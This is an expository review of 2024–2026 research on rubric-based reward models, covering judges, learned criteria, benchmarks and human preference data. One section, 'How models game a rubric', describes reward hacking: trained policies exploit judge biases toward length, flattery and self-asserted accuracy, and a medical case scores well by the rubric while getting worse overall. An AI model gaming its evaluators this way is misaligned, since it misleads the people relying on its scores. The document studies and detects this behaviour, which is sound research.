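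In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train two models in turn. The rubric writer reads the prompt and writes a rubric, and the judge uses the rubric to choose between two responses. While the rubric writer stays fixed, the judge learns to match people's choices. Then the judge stays fixed, and the rubric writer gets a reward of 1 when its rubric leads the judge to the response people chose, and 0 otherwise. Keeping one model fixed gives the other a stable training signal. The judge is trained first because a poor judge would give the rubric writer misleading feedback. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%.

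In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. An earlier judge preferred a response about armed conflict. The trained writer's rubric began by requiring the response to address thumb wars, and the judge using it chose correctly. Anyone could have written that rule, but it had to fit this prompt.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, build a bank of about 1,000 reusable criteria instead. They show a language model a preferred response and a rejected one, and ask what separates them. Training then gives each criterion a weight and learns which criteria suit which prompts. To compare responses X and Y, the system calculates

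F = the sum of (relevance to the prompt × weight × judge's verdict)

over about six criteria. A verdict is positive if it favours X and negative if it favours Y. The training loss includes log(1 + e^−F), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with F in place of the difference between two scores. The model still learns from comparisons, but a person can now read the criteria that make up the score.

After each round, the researchers derive new criteria from the pairs that the system gets wrong or only barely right. The name comes from support vector machines, which classify cases using a boundary set by the cases nearest to it. When the researchers asked what makes a response good, instead of what separates the two responses in a pair, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 73.5%. As with essays, it seems easier to find useful criteria by comparing two texts than by describing a good one.

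The weights mattered even more. With the same selected criteria weighted equally, accuracy was only 64.3%, so the list of criteria contained only part of what the system had learned from people's choices.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, leave the judge untrained and improve a written guideline for making rubrics. The judge lists the differences between two responses, writes weighted criteria about them, and marks each criterion from −2 to 2. A program averages the marks. To improve the guideline, another model proposes additions, deletions and changes, and the system keeps the versions that agree best with about 2,000 human choices. This raised accuracy on one benchmark from 85.4% to 90.7%. When the judge wrote its criteria before seeing the responses, accuracy fell to 86.2%, which gives some support to Sadler.

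#### Comparison with a bare score

The reward model in OpenAI's summariser gave each text a single number with no reasons. The table compares the new systems with later models of that type, mostly from the Skywork family.

| Rubric system and test | With rubrics | With a bare score |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: policy's instruction-following after training | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| Xu and colleagues: policy's results on two tests of general assistance | 51.7 | 47.9 |
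| Sun and colleagues: choices on RubricBench, a set of difficult pairs | 82.8 | 61.0 |
| Sun and colleagues: choices on three general benchmarks | 87.2 | 90.3 |
| Jia and colleagues: choices on four benchmarks, best judge | 89.4 | 84.3 |
| Jia and colleagues: the same benchmarks, both systems built on Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| Jia and colleagues: policy's average on five tests after training | 71.3 | 68.4 |

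Rubrics do better in most of these comparisons, but some of the comparisons are unfair. The best judge Jia and colleagues used has 235 billion parameters, while the best bare-score model has eight billion. The comparison where both systems start from the same small model is better evidence, although the rubric system still does more computation per decision. About three quarters of the gain in the last row comes from one of the five tests.

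RubricBench suits explicit criteria because it contains pairs in which superficial features often mislead a judge. On the broader benchmarks, the bare score did better than Sun and colleagues' system. Sun and colleagues also tested Xu and colleagues' rubric writer and judge on RubricBench, where they scored only 48.6% together, slightly worse than guessing. A rubric writer that does well on familiar tests can evidently fail on others.

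RubricBench also includes human-written rubrics for each prompt. With these, the judge reached 83.1%, almost the same as with learned criteria, but the two sets of rubrics led to different results on 26.8% of pairs. Each set was sensible in general but could be wrong for a particular request. When one user asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school, the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric correctly required a revised text. In another pair, the human rubric rewarded an email for completeness when the user had wanted something short.

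### When a rubric makes the judge worse

A judge with a bad rubric can do worse than one with no rubric. If the only criterion for the library passage were whether a summary names the council and the street, the judge would favour Candidate B, which names both, over Candidate A, which names neither.

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured this effect on pairs in which the worse response looks more polished. They trained two small language models as judges and had the original models write five rubrics for each pair. GPT-5 then graded the rubrics from 1 to 5. The researchers used 300 pairs that each had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one poor one (1 or 2).

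| Judge's accuracy | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random rubric | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good rubric | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor rubric | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Good rubrics raised accuracy by 8.2 and 13.6 points, and poor ones lowered it by about as much. Judges followed both kinds, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out on average.

The result is partly circular. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so a rubric could earn a better grade by favoring the response people had preferred. The experiment shows that suitable criteria help, but not that anyone could identify them without already knowing which response people had preferred.

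Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a judge to classify rubrics as helpful or misleading and to disregard the misleading ones. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, the Qwen version was correct about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a judge without this training. To reject a rubric, the judge must be using something besides the rubric. It learned this from labelled comparisons, so even here part of the standard was not in the written criteria.

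### How models game a rubric

Training against a rubric puts pressure on both the judge and the list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + random noise

A policy can raise its score by appealing to the judge's biases, which include preferences for long answers, flattery and text that asserts its own quality. For example, a careless judge might credit a summary with accuracy because it ends with "every claim above comes from the passage".

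To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge from a different model family mark the same responses every 20 training steps. One warning sign is the share of all criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects. If the training judge passes nine of ten criteria and the stronger judge rejects three of those nine, the share is 30%. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so this share measures disagreement between the judges, not the true error rate.

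Even a perfect judge wouldn't solve the problem if the rubric were incomplete. None of the three library criteria limits length, so a policy could get full marks by copying the passage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a real case from training on medical questions with a strong judge. Three leading models of 2026 compared the trained policy's answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

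The two methods therefore favoured different answers on at least 64% of the prompts (85.8 + 78.4 − 100 = 64.2). Training had improved the answers by the written standard but made them worse by an unwritten one. Language models made both sets of judgements, so people might not have shared the second preference. But because the same models judged both times, criteria missing from the written standard are a more likely explanation for the disagreement than a weak judge.

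### Reading the reasons out of preference data

Researchers can also start from choices people have already made and look for the reasons behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives plain-language principles from preference data, then uses AI judges to test how well those principles account for the choices. People can read the principles and notice biases they wouldn't want a model to learn.

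Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features of the responses themselves. They turn each response into a list of numbers, which a network called a sparse autoencoder breaks down into features, only a few of which are active in any one text. People can describe many of these features in words. The researchers then find the features that best predict which response people chose. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, they report that a small number of readable features account for most of the preference signal that black-box models capture across seven datasets. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

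A short list of features can capture "most of the signal" and still get many choices wrong. Suppose a black-box model predicts 70% of choices correctly, when guessing would get 50%. A list that captured 60% of that 20-point advantage would predict 62% of choices. The other 38% would include choices that the black-box model couldn't predict either.

The features also needn't be good reasons for a choice. One concept in the earlier work was "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", which is easy to state and may predict choices well, but nobody would define good writing that way. If a few such features explain most of what reward models learn, the models have captured less unspoken taste than their developers might hope. People's taste could still be more complex, because reward models may have missed part of it.

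The pairs in the dataset also affect what the method can find. If both responses in every pair had the same length, no analysis of the choices could reveal a preference for length. So researchers can study taste by choosing pairs of equally correct responses.

### Taste with the errors taken out

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts by language models, from poems and stories to speeches and product manuals. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the request, and tried to make the two texts in each pair similar in length. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable writing, and a 3 meant writing that was creative and good enough to publish. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge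 for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, lists the qualities being judged as creativity, style and emotional resonance.

Four reward models that output only a score chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 language models acting as judges did so 53.9% of the time. Reward models had scored about 95% on a benchmark that emphasised safety, facts and following instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors rather than to recognise good writing.

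Some models scored above these averages. One reward model chose correctly on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, far more than chance would explain, and the best general judge reached 68.7%. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. But two other models of that type scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the high scores.

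That high score is also in doubt, because Xu and colleagues report 59.8% for the same model on this benchmark. Their own rubric system scored highest in their comparison, at 63.2%. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the cautious conclusion is that models using learned rubrics or their own written reasoning recognise good writing only somewhat better than chance. The models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

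The benchmark has other weaknesses:

- Two different reward models have almost identical results in English, down to the individual genres, which looks like a copying error.
- Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably has only 11 pairs. One model's apparently disastrous 18.2% would then be two correct choices out of 11.
- The preferred English texts vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, so the researchers matched length only loosely.
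- A pair needed two of its three annotators to agree on which text was better. Three people who each pick a side always produce such a majority, so the rule excludes only some pairs with tied scores. A required gap of at least one point helps more.

The benchmark's standard of quality is partly written down. Annotators had eight hours of training with a rubric, 50 practice examples and group discussion of their disagreements. The rubric required "genuine creativity, stylistic flair, and deep engagement", but annotators had to decide mostly for themselves whether a text had these qualities. Like OpenAI's labellers, they learned what the words meant from examples.

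### Unstated quality, or noise and bias

Written criteria predict many of people's choices, but not all. The rest may reflect quality that nobody has managed to put into words. Or they may come mostly from bias and chance, since the formula for a judge's score also applies to human judges.

Some of the choices that a rubric fails to predict must be due to chance. A rubric that predicted one OpenAI researcher's choices 73% of the time would do as well as a colleague predicting them, so the other 27% shouldn't be treated as evidence of criteria that can't be put into words. General readers in the study of literary imitation agreed with each other even less, barely more than chance would predict.

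But the expert readers in that study agreed much more often about the same passages, so their choices weren't just random. The medical example suggests the same, because the judges noticed something in the answers that the rubric had left out. Neither result proves that the missing element is quality. Nearly all the experts came from similar writing programmes and may share a taste that other good readers would reject, and the medical judges may share a bias.

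Researchers could test this by showing new readers the pairs on which the rubric and the original choices disagree. An even split would suggest noise. If the new readers sided with the original readers, both groups would be responding to something the rubric lacks. The researchers could then suggest what that might be, such as headings or a confident tone, and ask the readers whether they still stood by their choices. If they didn't, as when some of the Norwegian law examiners admitted being swayed by presentation, there would be good reason to call the influence bias. If they did, the researchers could add that feature to the rubric as a new criterion.

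Sun and colleagues examined the 42 RubricBench pairs that the judge got wrong with both the learned and the human rubrics. They attributed these failures to subjective preferences, limits in the judge's ability and errors in the labels.

Some of the remainder may also come from not accounting for who the readers were. A rubric written for residents will wrongly predict many of the finance officers' choices. A researcher who didn't know about the two groups might call those choices noise, or evidence of a quality too subtle to describe, even though any of the finance officers could have explained them in a sentence.
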